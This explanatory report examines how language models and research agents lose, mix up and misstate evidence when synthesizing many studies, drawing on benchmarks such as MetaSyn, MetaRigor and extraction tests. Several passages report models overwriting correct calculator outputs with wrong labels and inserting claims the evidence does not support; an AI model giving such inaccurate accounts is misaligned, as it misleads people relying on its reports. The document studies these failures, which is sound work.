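# How errors compound when language models synthesize evidence from dozens of sources

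## How a model combines many sources, and where errors enter

Evidence synthesis means combining the findings of many sources into one answer to a stated question. Its most formal versions are in medicine, where a systematic review follows a written protocol for finding, selecting and judging studies, and a meta-analysis statistically combines their results into one pooled estimate, such as "the drug lowers the death rate by 12 percent". A single review can take a team months or years by hand. People now give some or all of this work to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some use a research agent, a language model that searches, reads and writes a cited report over many steps; companies sell these agents as "deep research". Models also synthesize evidence outside science, for example when someone asks one to draw overall conclusions from a year of incident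 logs or a stack of safety evaluations.

Suppose someone asks a model whether exercise classes reduce falls among people over 65, and medical databases contain 40 relevant reports. The model works in five stages: retrieval, screening, extraction, combination and writing. Each stage can use only the output of the previous one.

### The five stages

Retrieval is the search for candidate sources. The model turns the question into search terms and gets back, say, 300 records, including 36 of the 40 relevant reports. Its recall (the share of relevant sources it found) is then 90 percent, and its precision (the share of retrieved sources that are relevant) is 12 percent. The search may miss a report on "balance training in a Danish care home" because the report doesn't contain the words "exercise" and "class". Later stages cannot recover a missed report, and *PARIS* (2026), which describes an automated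 review system, uses this to show how errors carry through a review. Agents also stop searching too soon. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 sort the logs of search agents by type of error. On one set of 100 web-search tasks, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered before it had the necessary evidence 75 times. On three other sets, the rate was between 20 and 40 percent.

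Screening decides which candidates count as evidence, and being on topic is not enough. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *MetaSyn* that two similar-looking articles can need opposite decisions because one has the wrong population, comparison group or follow-up period. For example, the protocol here excludes a trial of exercise classes for stroke patients aged 50, even though it is on topic. Models lose many good sources at this stage, about half in the *MetaSyn* tests. They are also inconsistent. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model can have similar recall but classify individual records differently, so two runs with 90 percent recall may miss different reports.

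Extraction copies the results out of the sources that remain. A study is an investigation, such as a trial, and a report is a document about it. A single trial may have a main paper, a supplement, a registry entry and a follow-up paper. Each of these reports may contain several numbers that could be taken as "the effect on falls", measured at six months or at twelve, among everyone who enrolled or only among those who attended. Lin and Yeh (2026) list the typical errors in their description of *meta-pipe*, their review pipeline, as reading the wrong table, confusing those two groups of participants and picking the wrong main outcome.

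In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced an error made by OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The task was to find deaths within 90 days in the stroke trial SELECT2. The agent reported 42 deaths among 178 treated patients and 44 among 174 others, but those were the figures for deaths in hospital. The correct figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. The error lowered the reported death rate among treated patients from 38 to 24 percent, and the wrong figures reached the final table. Both sets of numbers appear in the trial's paper, so checking only that "42/178" is in the source would not catch the error.

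The model then combines the extracted results into one, either by pooling them in a meta-analysis or by weighing them in words. Errors and gaps from extraction carry over into this step. For another stroke trial, *meta-pipe* reported that 58 patients died or needed constant care, while the reference count was 36, and the 58 went into the statistics unchanged. For a different outcome, the agent Codex returned results from only one of six studies, which left too little to pool. Combining results can also introduce new errors, most commonly double counting, which means treating reports that derive from one source as separate evidence.

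A model can introduce errors when it writes up a correct result. In one run that Xie, Li and colleagues recorded with one of their safeguards removed, the model called a calculator eight times to judge how precise the evidence was. The calculator returned the right label every time, but the model replaced four of the eight with wrong ones in its final output. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that models leave out details that limit a finding, which makes it look more general than the source allows. They also fill gaps with claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. Yu and colleagues found such claims in 25 of 100 reports by a research agent running on GPT-5, and in 80 of 100 by another running on Step-3.5-Flash.

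### Dropped sources, conflation and false consensus

A dropped source is a relevant source missing from the final synthesis, no matter when it was lost. Suppose one of the 40 reports describes a trial in which the classes led to more falls, because tired participants stumbled on the way home. The search returns this report, but the model rejects it at screening and then writes in the synthesis that no trial found any harm.

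Conflation means attaching a finding to the wrong study, group, measure or test condition, or merging two findings into one. Suppose another of the 40 sources gives a 30 percent drop in falls after six months and a 5 percent drop after twelve. If the synthesis cites it for a 30 percent drop after a year, the claim is wrong even though the source exists and contains that number.

False consensus occurs when a synthesis reports or implies agreement that its independent sources do not support. For example, if twelve of the 40 reports find that the classes prevent fractures, but nine of those twelve describe the same trial in Sydney, the synthesis should report that four trials agree, not twelve studies. A model may also create false consensus by writing that "studies consistently show" a benefit when the results are evenly split, or by omitting the dissenting reports, which leaves only those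 that agree.

### When errors add up and when they cancel

Losses compound across stages. Retrieval finds 90 percent of the 40 reports, which leaves 36. Screening keeps 80 percent of those, about 29, and extraction gets usable results from 90 percent of the 29, about 26. The answer therefore rests on about 65 percent of the evidence (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648), even though each stage keeps at least 80 percent of what it receives. Multiplying the rates does not require errors at different stages to be independent, provided that each rate is measured on the sources that actually reached that stage. Published scores often do not meet this condition because developers mostly test one stage at a time, on clean inputs. A screening score measured on a tidy list of candidates may not hold for the list that a real search produces.

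Suppose a model copies one number from each of 40 reports into a table, with a 93 percent chance of getting each number right. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.07, or 2.8, and the chance that the table has no errors is 0.93^40, or about 5 percent.

The second figure holds only if the errors are independent. If the 40 values instead sit in eight tables of five, and the model reads each table either entirely right or entirely wrong, the expected number of errors is still 2.8. But the chance of no errors rises to 56 percent (0.93 to the eighth power), and any failure produces at least five wrong values. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) assumes independence in its model of long agent tasks, where every step must succeed, and acknowledges that real runs depart from this assumption. One reason is that errors already in a model's working text make further errors more likely.

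How much 2.8 wrong values distort the answer depends a good deal on whether they err in the same direction. Suppose the model takes a plain average over the 40 reports, and misreadings push each value up or down at random, typically by 5 percentage points. The errors largely cancel, and the average is typically off by less than one point. Now suppose the model errs by only 2 points per report but always upward, because it keeps using the result for people who attended the classes instead of the result for everyone who enrolled. The average is then off by 2 points, even though each error is smaller. With 400 reports it would still be off by 2 points, but it would look more trustworthy because its margin of error would be narrower.

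Dropping 14 of the 40 reports at random makes the answer less certain without biasing it, while dropping the reports that found no benefit biases it toward a benefit. The inconsistency between screening runs is at least partly random, so repeating the run can expose it. Models also tend to leave out a finding's limits, which always makes the finding look broader, and repeating the run does not help with that.

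Errors don't always cancel out. A meta-analysis gives large trials more weight, so errors in the other entries may not offset an error in the largest trial's entry. Some conclusions also depend on every entry rather than on an average. If one of 40 trials found harm and the model misses it, the conclusion "No trial found any harm" is false even if the other 39 entries are accurate.

### One pass or layers

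The simplest design puts all 40 reports into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and has the model answer in one pass. The model can then compare any report with any other, but it may not use all of the text. Models favor material in some positions over others, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites this bias as a reason to doubt that long context windows have made other designs unnecessary.

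*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested one-pass reading with questions that require a small judgment on each of many items and then a count, such as which label is most frequent in a long list of messages. At 128,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words), most models scored below 50 percent. They made the individual judgments easily but had trouble finding the relevant items and adding them up. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the scores are better evidence of where one-pass reading fails than of how often it fails now.

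The alternative is to summarize in layers. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes the two usual forms. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each piece separately and then merges the summaries, level by level, until one remains. In incremental updating, it revises a single running summary after each new piece.

When a model combines sources in layers, it first loses information in the bottom layer, where it must decide what to note from each piece before it knows what the others contain. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list split among several workers. Each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its part, because the answer may be lost if each returns only its second-smallest. Similarly, notes on two reports of the same trial will not show that the trial is the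 same unless both include its registration number.

The second place errors enter is the merging. Each rewrite risks losing or inventing something, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that the way merges are layered determines how many times a source is rewritten. With 40 reports, a running summary rewrites the earliest material up to 39 times, while merging in pairs rewrites it at most six times. If every rewrite kept 98 percent of the content, about 45 percent of the first report would survive in the running summary and about 89 percent would survive pairwise merging.

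*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in small invented games with hidden rules, so notes could be graded fact by fact. Either a single agent played eight rounds with its full history, or eight agents played one round each. In the chain of eight, each agent wrote the next a note of at most 300 characters, based only on the previous note and its own round. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain. Liu then let each agent see the full record of earlier rounds when writing its note, with the same 300-character limit. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries rather than from the length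 limit.

The notes suggest why. For the two strong models, a correct fact in one note survived into the next almost nine times in ten, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven. Writers also repeated false statements far more often than they corrected them. A rule that takes several rounds to see never got into the notes, because no single writer had seen enough rounds. These results come from games, and Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in literature reviews, but the mechanism plausibly carries over. For example, if exercise classes work only when an instructor is present, that pattern may not be visible in any single report, and a running summary that keeps only each report's conclusion will have dropped the details needed to notice it.

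Neither design is better on every task. Xu and colleagues express the quality of a layered answer as the product of three ratios, which measure how good an answer perfect notes would allow, how close the actual merging step comes to it, and how much of that quality remains when the model writes its own notes. In their tests on 128,000-token inputs, with GPT-4o and other models of 2024, splitting helped with summaries and questions about long texts, but did badly when the model had to name a masked speaker from clues spread through a whole script. Anchan and Sen calculated for one model, on a task of reconciling a ledger, that splitting should start to help at about ten steps, and it did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. But *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) found no gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on documents of 100 pages or more.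 The model scored 0.193 with splitting and 0.204 without, because the merging step could not recover evidence that had been missed in every part.

Several teams therefore keep the sources available to the later steps. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify invented content. They passed original passages to later merges, along with the summaries or in place of them. With Llama 3.1 models, on court files and novels, this beat plain merging on nearly every measure. *SLIDERS* (2026) describes a system that stores what the model extracts from each piece in a database and reconciles the entries, so a result from the first report can be counted without passing through 39 rewrites.

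## Studies dropped when models redo published meta-analyses

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tests how many sources models drop by giving them questions that experts have already answered and comparing the models' lists of studies with the experts'. The test is built from 422 meta-analyses published in *Nature* Portfolio journals. The models left out about half of the studies the experts had included, even when the search had already found nearly all of them.

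Some figures in circulation are out of date. The abstract of an earlier version, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio* (2026), reports 442 meta-analyses, a search recall of 90.9 percent and a best final recall of 52.7 percent. The current version reports 422, 91.7 percent and 51.2 percent.

### How the test works

One of the 422 reviews asks whether people who have recovered from depression relapse less often if they keep taking antidepressants. It included 40 trials. About 50 annotators, mostly students, recorded each review's question, rules for which studies count, included studies and main conclusion. The team then looked up the listed titles in PubMed, a free index of medical articles. For the antidepressant review, they matched 33 articles, which they used as the answer key.

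The articles for all the reviews are in one shared corpus of 140,585 articles. Most of the rest of the corpus is related results from the same PubMed searches, so many of the wrong candidates look plausible. For example, one review covers trials that compared time-restricted eating plus exercise with exercise alone. The search for it also returns trials of other diets or exercise programs, plans for trials, and earlier reviews of the subject.

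The team held out 86 reviews for testing and scored each system on retrieval, selection and conclusion. For retrieval, it measured the recall of the search against the answer key. For selection, it used the same key to measure the recall and precision of the final report's list of included articles. For the conclusion, it checked whether the report's answer (positive, negative or mixed) matched that of the original review. "Mixed" also covers null results and purely descriptive conclusions.

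### Where the studies go missing

Few of the studies are lost in the search. The team trained a search tool on reviews outside the test set, and its first 200 results contained 91.7 percent of the right articles. For an average review, those 200 results included about 17 right articles and 183 others.

In the simplest system, the model gets the titles, years and abstracts of those 200 articles and the review's eligibility rules in one prompt, then writes a report in one pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed 51.2 percent of the right articles, GLM-5.1 51.0 percent and GPT-5.4 48.4 percent. Between 71 and 77 percent of the articles they listed were right, so the models omitted far more right articles than they added wrong ones.

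These averages weight every review equally, which hides a worse result for large reviews. The average answer key has 19.5 articles, and GPT-5.4 listed 8.5 of them on average, or 44 percent of all the articles it should have listed.

Better search helped only partly. Replacing a standard keyword search with the trained tool raised the three models' final recall by 6 to 10 points. On a subset of 12 reviews, the team also varied how many search results GPT-5.4 received. Increasing the number from 5 to 200 raised the share of right articles the model received from 33.4 to 91.0 percent, but the share it listed in its report rose only from 17.5 to 36.5 percent. The model therefore listed about half of the right articles it received with 5 results, and 40 percent with 200.

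The team also built ProtoMA, a pipeline using GPT-5.4 that runs several searches, screens each article in a separate step, extracts information from those it keeps, and then writes the report. Its searches found 79.3 percent of the articles in the answer key, 49.0 percent of those passed screening, and 39.3 percent of the full answer key reached the report. (Multiplying the first two rates gives 38.9 percent. The small difference comes from averaging over reviews.) Every article that passed screening appeared in the report, so all the losses after the search happened at screening.

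This doesn't show that a separate screening step is worse than a single pass, because ProtoMA had to write its own eligibility rules, while the one-pass models received the original review's rules. ProtoMA also screened studies using only the first 500 characters of each abstract, which is often less than half of it.

Different systems dropped partly different studies. The team tested twelve combinations of system and search tool. Together, their searches found 95.0 percent of the right articles, and their reports listed 75.7 percent. The best single system listed 51.2 percent, so combining several systems' lists would have recovered many of the dropped studies. But a combined list would also include every system's wrong choices, and the team doesn't report its precision.

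### When the model received only the right studies

To test whether the 183 wrong candidates had distracted GPT-5.4, Xie, Su and colleagues gave it only the articles in the answer key, with the same instructions and no limit on the length of its list. It still listed only 48.0 percent of them. Eight of the 86 reports listed none, and without those eight the average is about 53 percent.

In a second control, GPT-5.4 again received 200 articles, but with all the right ones at the top, and it listed 48.6 percent of them. Taking the first 12 articles without reading anything would have captured 74.4 percent, with slightly higher precision. So for GPT-5.4 in a single pass, neither poor search nor distraction explains most of the loss.

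Two explanations remain. GPT-5.4 may have excluded many of the articles as ineligible, or it may have listed only the main studies. The first is somewhat less likely because recall hardly moved, from 48.4 to 47.4 percent, when the team removed the written eligibility rules from the prompt and let GPT-5.4 formulate its own. If the model had been applying the written rules too strictly, removing them should have made more of a difference. But it still had the question and a description of the population, treatment and outcome, and it may have applied those too strictly. The team ran these controls only on GPT-5.4, and the other two models may drop studies for other reasons.

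### Short lists from research agents

The team also tested two open-source research agents, GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, both running on GPT-5.4. GPT-Researcher listed 5.5 articles per report and Open Deep Research 4.5, and about three quarters of these were right. But the lists covered only 30.3 and 27.2 percent of the answer key, respectively.

One reason is that the agents saw fewer articles. GPT-Researcher saw 47 different articles per review, and Open Deep Research saw 36. Each agent's searches often returned the same articles again. On the 12-review subset, GPT-Researcher made 13 searches that returned 260 results but only 48 different articles. When the team put the right articles at the top of GPT-Researcher's search results, its recall rose from 30.3 to 48.8 percent, perhaps partly because early finds influence what an agent searches for next. With this change, it saw 93.6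 percent of the answer key, so it too left out about half of the right articles it found.

GPT-5.5, which graded the reports, also rated the agents' reports among the best organized, giving them about 4 out of 5 for structure, compared with 2.5 to 3.1 for the one-pass reports. These grades matched human preferences only loosely, but a reader who judges a synthesis by its organization could easily prefer the reports that cite the fewest studies.

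The following results are for all six systems with the trained search tool.

| System | Model | Right articles listed (%) | Listed articles that were right (%) | Articles listed per report | Direction of conclusion correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2 | 71.1 | 12.6 | 51.2 |
| One pass | GLM-5.1 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 12.0 | 51.2 |
| One pass | GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 55.8 |
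| ProtoMA | GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 62.9 | 9.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-5.4 | 30.3 | 76.7 | 5.5 | 52.3 |
| Open Deep Research | GPT-5.4 | 27.2 | 75.6 | 4.5 | 51.2 |

With the strongest search tool, every system got the direction of the conclusion wrong in at least 40 percent of the reviews. With the two weaker tools, the one-pass models got it right in 52.3 to 61.6 percent, so no configuration did better than 62 percent. GPT-5.5 graded the direction of each report's conclusion and agreed with human annotators 91 percent of the time, so grading errors probably explain little of the low scores.

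The scores are too close to rank the systems, since the gap between 51.2 and 59.3 percent is only seven reviews out of 86. There is also no clear link between listing more studies and getting the direction right. ProtoMA listed 39 percent of the studies and has the highest direction score in the table, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed the most studies and ties for the lowest. Across all twelve configurations, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.2.

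### Whether an unlisted study was also unused

*MetaSyn* counts an article as included if the report lists or cites it. In ProtoMA, an unlisted article was unused, because the pipeline rejected it before extracting anything from it. The one-pass systems are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 had all 200 abstracts in its context, and some that it didn't name may have influenced its conclusion. The 48 percent therefore measures what the model reported using. The share that influenced its answer could be higher or lower, but readers can't check studies the report doesn't name.

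A second problem is that the systems mostly judged titles and abstracts, while the original reviewers could read whole papers. Some eligibility rules depend on details that abstracts leave out. One test review covers how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programs, a role that article titles seldom mention, and all three search tools did badly on it. Rejecting such an article may be reasonable based on the title and abstract alone, but a human reviewer would normally keep it and get the full text. The corpus contains full text for 57 percent of its articles, but the one-pass systems did not use it.

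The answer key is also incomplete, because the team could match on average only 67.7 percent of the titles listed in the test reviews to PubMed records. The average test review reported about 29 included studies or articles, of which 19.5 are in the key. The rest may be in other databases, trial registries or conference proceedings. All the recall figures therefore cover only the evidence that is easiest to find, and a system that searched only PubMed would miss a larger share of the full list. GPT-5.4's 8.5 correct articles are 29 percent of the full 29, though it had no chance of finding most of those outside the key.

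The answer key also makes some reasonable choices look wrong. The corpus contains studies that came out after the original reviewers' search, so the reviewers could not have included them. Among the top 20 search results for each review, 1,135 in total were not in the answer key, and 55 percent of these dated from a later year than the original search. Some of these later studies may be good evidence on the question. This affects the precision scores more than the recall scores, because including a newer study doesn't require leaving out an older one.

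### Whether losing half the studies changes the answer

*MetaSyn* can't show whether the models reached wrong conclusions because studies were missing or because they misread the studies they had. It doesn't pool the studies' results into an estimate, so it can't show how much the missing studies would have changed that estimate. It also gives no direction score for the control in which GPT-5.4 received only the right studies, and it doesn't compare reviews where a system found most of the evidence with those where it found little. For much the same reason, *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) argues that tests of automated screening should compare the results of the review as well as recall.

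Older work on human reviews gives some idea of how much dropped studies can matter. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated 2,512 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, after removing the studies that various shortcuts would miss. One shortcut, excluding trials with fewer than 100 participants, kept 52.3 percent of all studies, close to the share the one-pass models listed.

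With half the studies dropped, a quarter of the meta-analyses had no usable data left, because the typical meta-analysis had only four studies to begin with. Among the rest, the estimated odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome between two groups, changed by less than 5 percent in 61 percent of cases and by 30 percent or more in 14 percent. About 5 percent of all the meta-analyses lost a statistically significant result and about 1 percent gained one. None switched from a significant effect in one direction to a significant effect in the other.

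On average, the changes did not favor the treatment or the control by much. So in this simulation, losing studies mainly made the answer less certain or left no answer, rather than reversing it. Two smaller comparisons had similar results. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* found that statistical significance rarely changed when reviewers searched only some databases but still found most of the studies. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, seven of nine shortened reviews supported the same conclusion as the full Cochrane review, and the other two had too little information left to support any conclusion.

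*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (Norman, Leeflang and colleagues, 2019) reports an even more reassuring result. Norman and colleagues used 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests to simulate software that ranks articles by likely relevance and lets reviewers stop screening early. The reviewers would have found 70 percent of the relevant studies on average, but the estimates would have been off by only 1.3 percent. They argue that an incomplete search can be as unbiased as a complete one if the studies it finds are essentially a random sample.

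There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to language models. First, the software in that simulation signaled to stop once it had enough studies for a reliable estimate, whereas GPT-5.4 left out half the evidence without any such check. Second, nobody has shown that the studies a model drops are a random sample. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* examines how selecting studies by abstract may favor those that found an effect, because abstracts tend to feature positive results. If so, a model that lists half the evidence would overstate the effect. The *MetaSyn* team could test this by comparing the results of the listed and unlisted articles, but has not yet extracted those results.

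In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to pool studies on whether messages written by language models persuade people more than messages written by humans. A 2025 meta-analysis by human researchers had already pooled seven studies on this question. The pipeline included five of those seven and added three others. It failed to find one of the two missing studies and could not download the other. Of the three additions, one was too new for the original review, one was a preprint from a site the original reviewers had not searched, and one measured which messages people preferred, which is a different question.

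The human review had found an effect of 0.020 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The pipeline found 0.143 (95 percent confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), which suggests that the language models were more persuasive than humans. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20, even though they lead to different conclusions about whether language models have an advantage. With that tolerance, any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would have counted as agreement, including one where humans were clearly more persuasive.

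Dropped studies probably don't explain the whole gap between the pipeline's review and the human one. Removing any single study from the pipeline's set made little difference, so the one irrelevant study can't account for the gap. The seven effect sizes that could be matched between the two reviews correlated at only 0.69, so the reviews also differed on studies they shared.

### Results with newer models

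*MetaSyn* tested models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and nobody has published a rerun with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Later studies with other designs suggest that newer models alone do not solve the problem.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports an August 2026 test in which seven commercial research agents were asked to find the studies behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The review's main table drew on 19 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7 percent of them on average, GPT-5.5 found 38.9 percent, and the others found fewer. Across its five runs, Opus 4.8 ranged from seven papers (37 percent) to fourteen (74 percent).

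The prompt asked for up to 20 papers. Mistral 3.5 returned only about four per run, about as few as the agents in *MetaSyn*. Opus 4.8 returned about 20, but the reviewers had not used many of them, so asking for a longer list doesn't guarantee a more complete one. The test covers only one small review of mostly old papers. The agents also searched the open web instead of a prepared corpus, so paywalls may have hidden some of the papers.

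*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 research agents in October 2026 and also found large gaps. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 57 percent for coverage, which measures how much of a topic's structure on Wikipedia a report covers. That score is only loosely comparable with a share of included studies.

The best result comes from *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which recovered 22 of 25 studies, or 88 percent. The other systems in the comparison recovered between 28 and 60 percent. In *MetaRigor*, two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, independently screened each article's title and abstract. Articles that both accepted went on to a full-text check, where a third model settled disagreements.

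The procedure seems to matter more than the choice of model. The general-purpose agents Codex and OpenHands recovered only 28 and 32 percent of the studies when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two models in *MetaRigor*. The *MetaRigor* system recovered 21 of the 25 studies (84 percent) whether both of its screeners used GPT-5.6 Luna or both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reported screening recall of otto-SR, a review system that also judges articles one at a time and reads full texts, is also much higher than any in *MetaSyn*. However, the *MetaRigor* test covered only five reviews with 822 candidate records, while *MetaSyn* starts from 140,585 articles. Because the test included only 25 studies, each one changes recall by four percentage points.

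## Results mixed up when numbers are copied out of studies

A study that passes screening can still enter the synthesis with the wrong result attached, because keeping a number together with what it measures is harder than copying it. Tan and D'Souza tested this with GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, presented in February 2026. The models did fairly well when asked for single facts, such as a study's country or sample size, but got almost no complete results entirely right.

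### How the test works

The test uses 52 papers from five fields, all of which report statistical associations between variables. The social science papers, for example, relate compassion to well-being and burnout, and the civil engineering papers relate features of hotel buildings to energy use. One expert recorded every association by hand, producing 1,147 effect sizes (measures of an association's strength, such as correlation coefficients).

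A complete record has five parts: the independent variable (the predictor), the dependent variable (the outcome), the statistical method, any special conditions and the effect size. Tan and D'Souza asked for more and more of these parts at once. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched and the model credited them to the right paper. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

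On average, the models scored 0.72 for country and 0.70 for sample size. They scored 0.44 for listing a paper's variables, 0.26 for pairing predictors with outcomes, 0.21 for adding the right statistical method to each pair, and 0.00 for complete records.

The models also did worse when they received all of a field's papers at once instead of one at a time. Qwen3-VL's overall score fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.28 to 0.24. But GPT-5.2's score on the simplest facts about each study rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

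### Four kinds of mix-up

One common error is reversing the roles of two variables. Suppose a paper uses nurses' compassion to predict their burnout, but the model records burnout as the predictor of compassion. Exact swaps like this made up 688 of the 4,430 wrong records (16 percent) in the tasks that asked for pairs, even though the papers labeled the roles in table headers and in the text.

If a model swaps a study's predictor and outcome, a correlation stays correct because it is the same in both directions, but a regression slope is usually wrong. For example, if burnout falls by 0.8 points for each extra point of compassion and the correlation is −0.4, then compassion falls by only 0.2 points for each extra point of burnout, because the two slopes multiply to the square of the correlation. The equivalent error in a clinical trial is to swap the treatment and control groups, which makes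 a beneficial treatment look harmful.

Models also attach results to the wrong analysis. For example, a hotel study might give a simple correlation between floor area and energy use in one table and a regression coefficient adjusted for occupancy in another. A model might identify the right variables but report the regression coefficient as the correlation. When the models read one paper at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong records (22 percent) paired variables correctly but gave them a method, effect size or condition from elsewhere. Most of these errors came from papers that use the same variables in several analyses. Similarly, in the SELECT2 error, an agent reported deaths in hospital as deaths within 90 days.

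When a paper has many results, models tend to merge some and omit others. A model might combine separate correlations for men and women into a single entry. The models recovered an average of 45 percent of the complete records from papers with one to five results, and 32 percent from papers with more than 30. These figures don't fit the F1 score of 0.00, which would require roughly 400 wrong records for every right one, far more than the models produced. The recall figures probably count looser matches, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the percentages.

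Models can also make the opposite error, splitting one set of results into several. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset on cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal powder. The model that extracted the data got 94.55 percent of individual fields right, but it split one paper's results into twelve "experiments" by separating strength measurements from hardness measurements. Anyone counting experiments would have overestimated the evidence, even though the numbers were real.

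Finally, a model may assign a number to the wrong item, for example by reporting the correlation for burnout as the one for well-being, which is in the next row of the table. Tan and D'Souza name this as a main failure but don't count how often it happened. The same error occurs with words. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a model extracting data from old animal studies at the drug company Roche read "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" as naming the animals' supplier. Models can also miss these errors when checking a table. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped rows and columns, and the model detected none of the 40 wrong cells.

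### What one wrong entry does to the answer

Tan and D'Souza also asked the models for simple statistics across each field's papers. The models extracted sample sizes fairly well, but they correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20 percent of the time. They got the average sample size wrong more than 60 percent of the time. Each percentage is based on at most 20 answers. The models also had to do the arithmetic without running code, so some errors may come from calculation rather than extraction.

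An average is also wrong if even one paper is missing, and the size of the error depends heavily on which one. The nine medical papers have sample sizes from 184 to 1,323,052, with an average of about 154,600. Leaving out the smallest study raises the average to about 173,900, while leaving out the largest lowers it to about 8,600.

If ten equally weighted trials each find an effect of 0.2, and the model reverses the sign of one when copying the results, the pooled effect falls from 0.2 to (9 × 0.2 − 0.2) / 10, or 0.16. The error reduces the estimate by a fifth, but the treatment still appears to work.

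Now suppose the reversed trial is large enough to carry half the weight. The pooled effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2), which is zero, so the treatment appears to do nothing. In general, the pooled effect is 0.2 × (1 − 2w), where w is the reversed trial's share of the weight. If w is above one half, the treatment appears harmful. The model's accuracy is 90 percent whatever the value of w, because it has made one extraction error.

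Statistical tests for disagreement between trials may detect the larger error but miss the smaller one. If each of the ten equal trials has a standard error of 0.15, the results vary no more than they would by chance, even with one trial reversed. In the second case, the large trial would have a standard error of 0.05 and would clearly conflict with the other nine, giving a careful reviewer reason to reread it.

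Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, measured how extraction errors changed the result of a real meta-analysis. The meta-analysis tested whether intercropping (growing two crops together) uses land more efficiently when the crops' growing seasons overlap less. Six open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, extracted data from 90 of the original 100 papers. Lu and colleagues then ran the original statistical analysis on each model's data.

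With the human-extracted data from those 90 papers, land efficiency rose by 0.290 (95 percent confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413) from complete overlap to complete separation. The six datasets that models extracted with a single prompt also gave positive relationships, five of them statistically significant, but most of the estimates were too large. The closest estimate, 0.295 from Qwen3.6-27B, had a confidence interval that included zero, unlike the one from the human-extracted data, and that model had produced usable output for only 48 of the 90 papers.

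Missing papers also affected the estimate. The original analysis of all 100 papers gave an effect of about 0.211. The team left out ten papers only because it couldn't reliably match their files to the human records, but the estimate for the remaining 90 was more than a third higher.

Lu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate procedures, a two-step workflow and a team of agents, but the single prompt had the best extraction score with all six models. In a sample of eight papers they examined by hand, the agents produced eight records for a paper that contained three and fifteen for a paper that contained two.

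### How much of the error is strict scoring

Some extraction scores make models look much worse than they are. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could extract 22 variables from each of 91 articles about AI systems that analyze brain scans. In the test, run on February 2, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the answers human reviewers had agreed on for 56.4 percent of items overall, Perplexity's Sonar Pro for 52.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 for 51.3 percent and GPT 5.2 for 46.5 percent.

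The team had sorted the variables by difficulty beforehand. The models scored between 88.9 and 92.9 percent on the simplest, such as publication year and type of AI. They scored between 47.0 and 63.3 percent on the middle group and between 2.7 and 15.5 percent on the hardest, which included the architecture of the model being studied and how the researchers had validated it.

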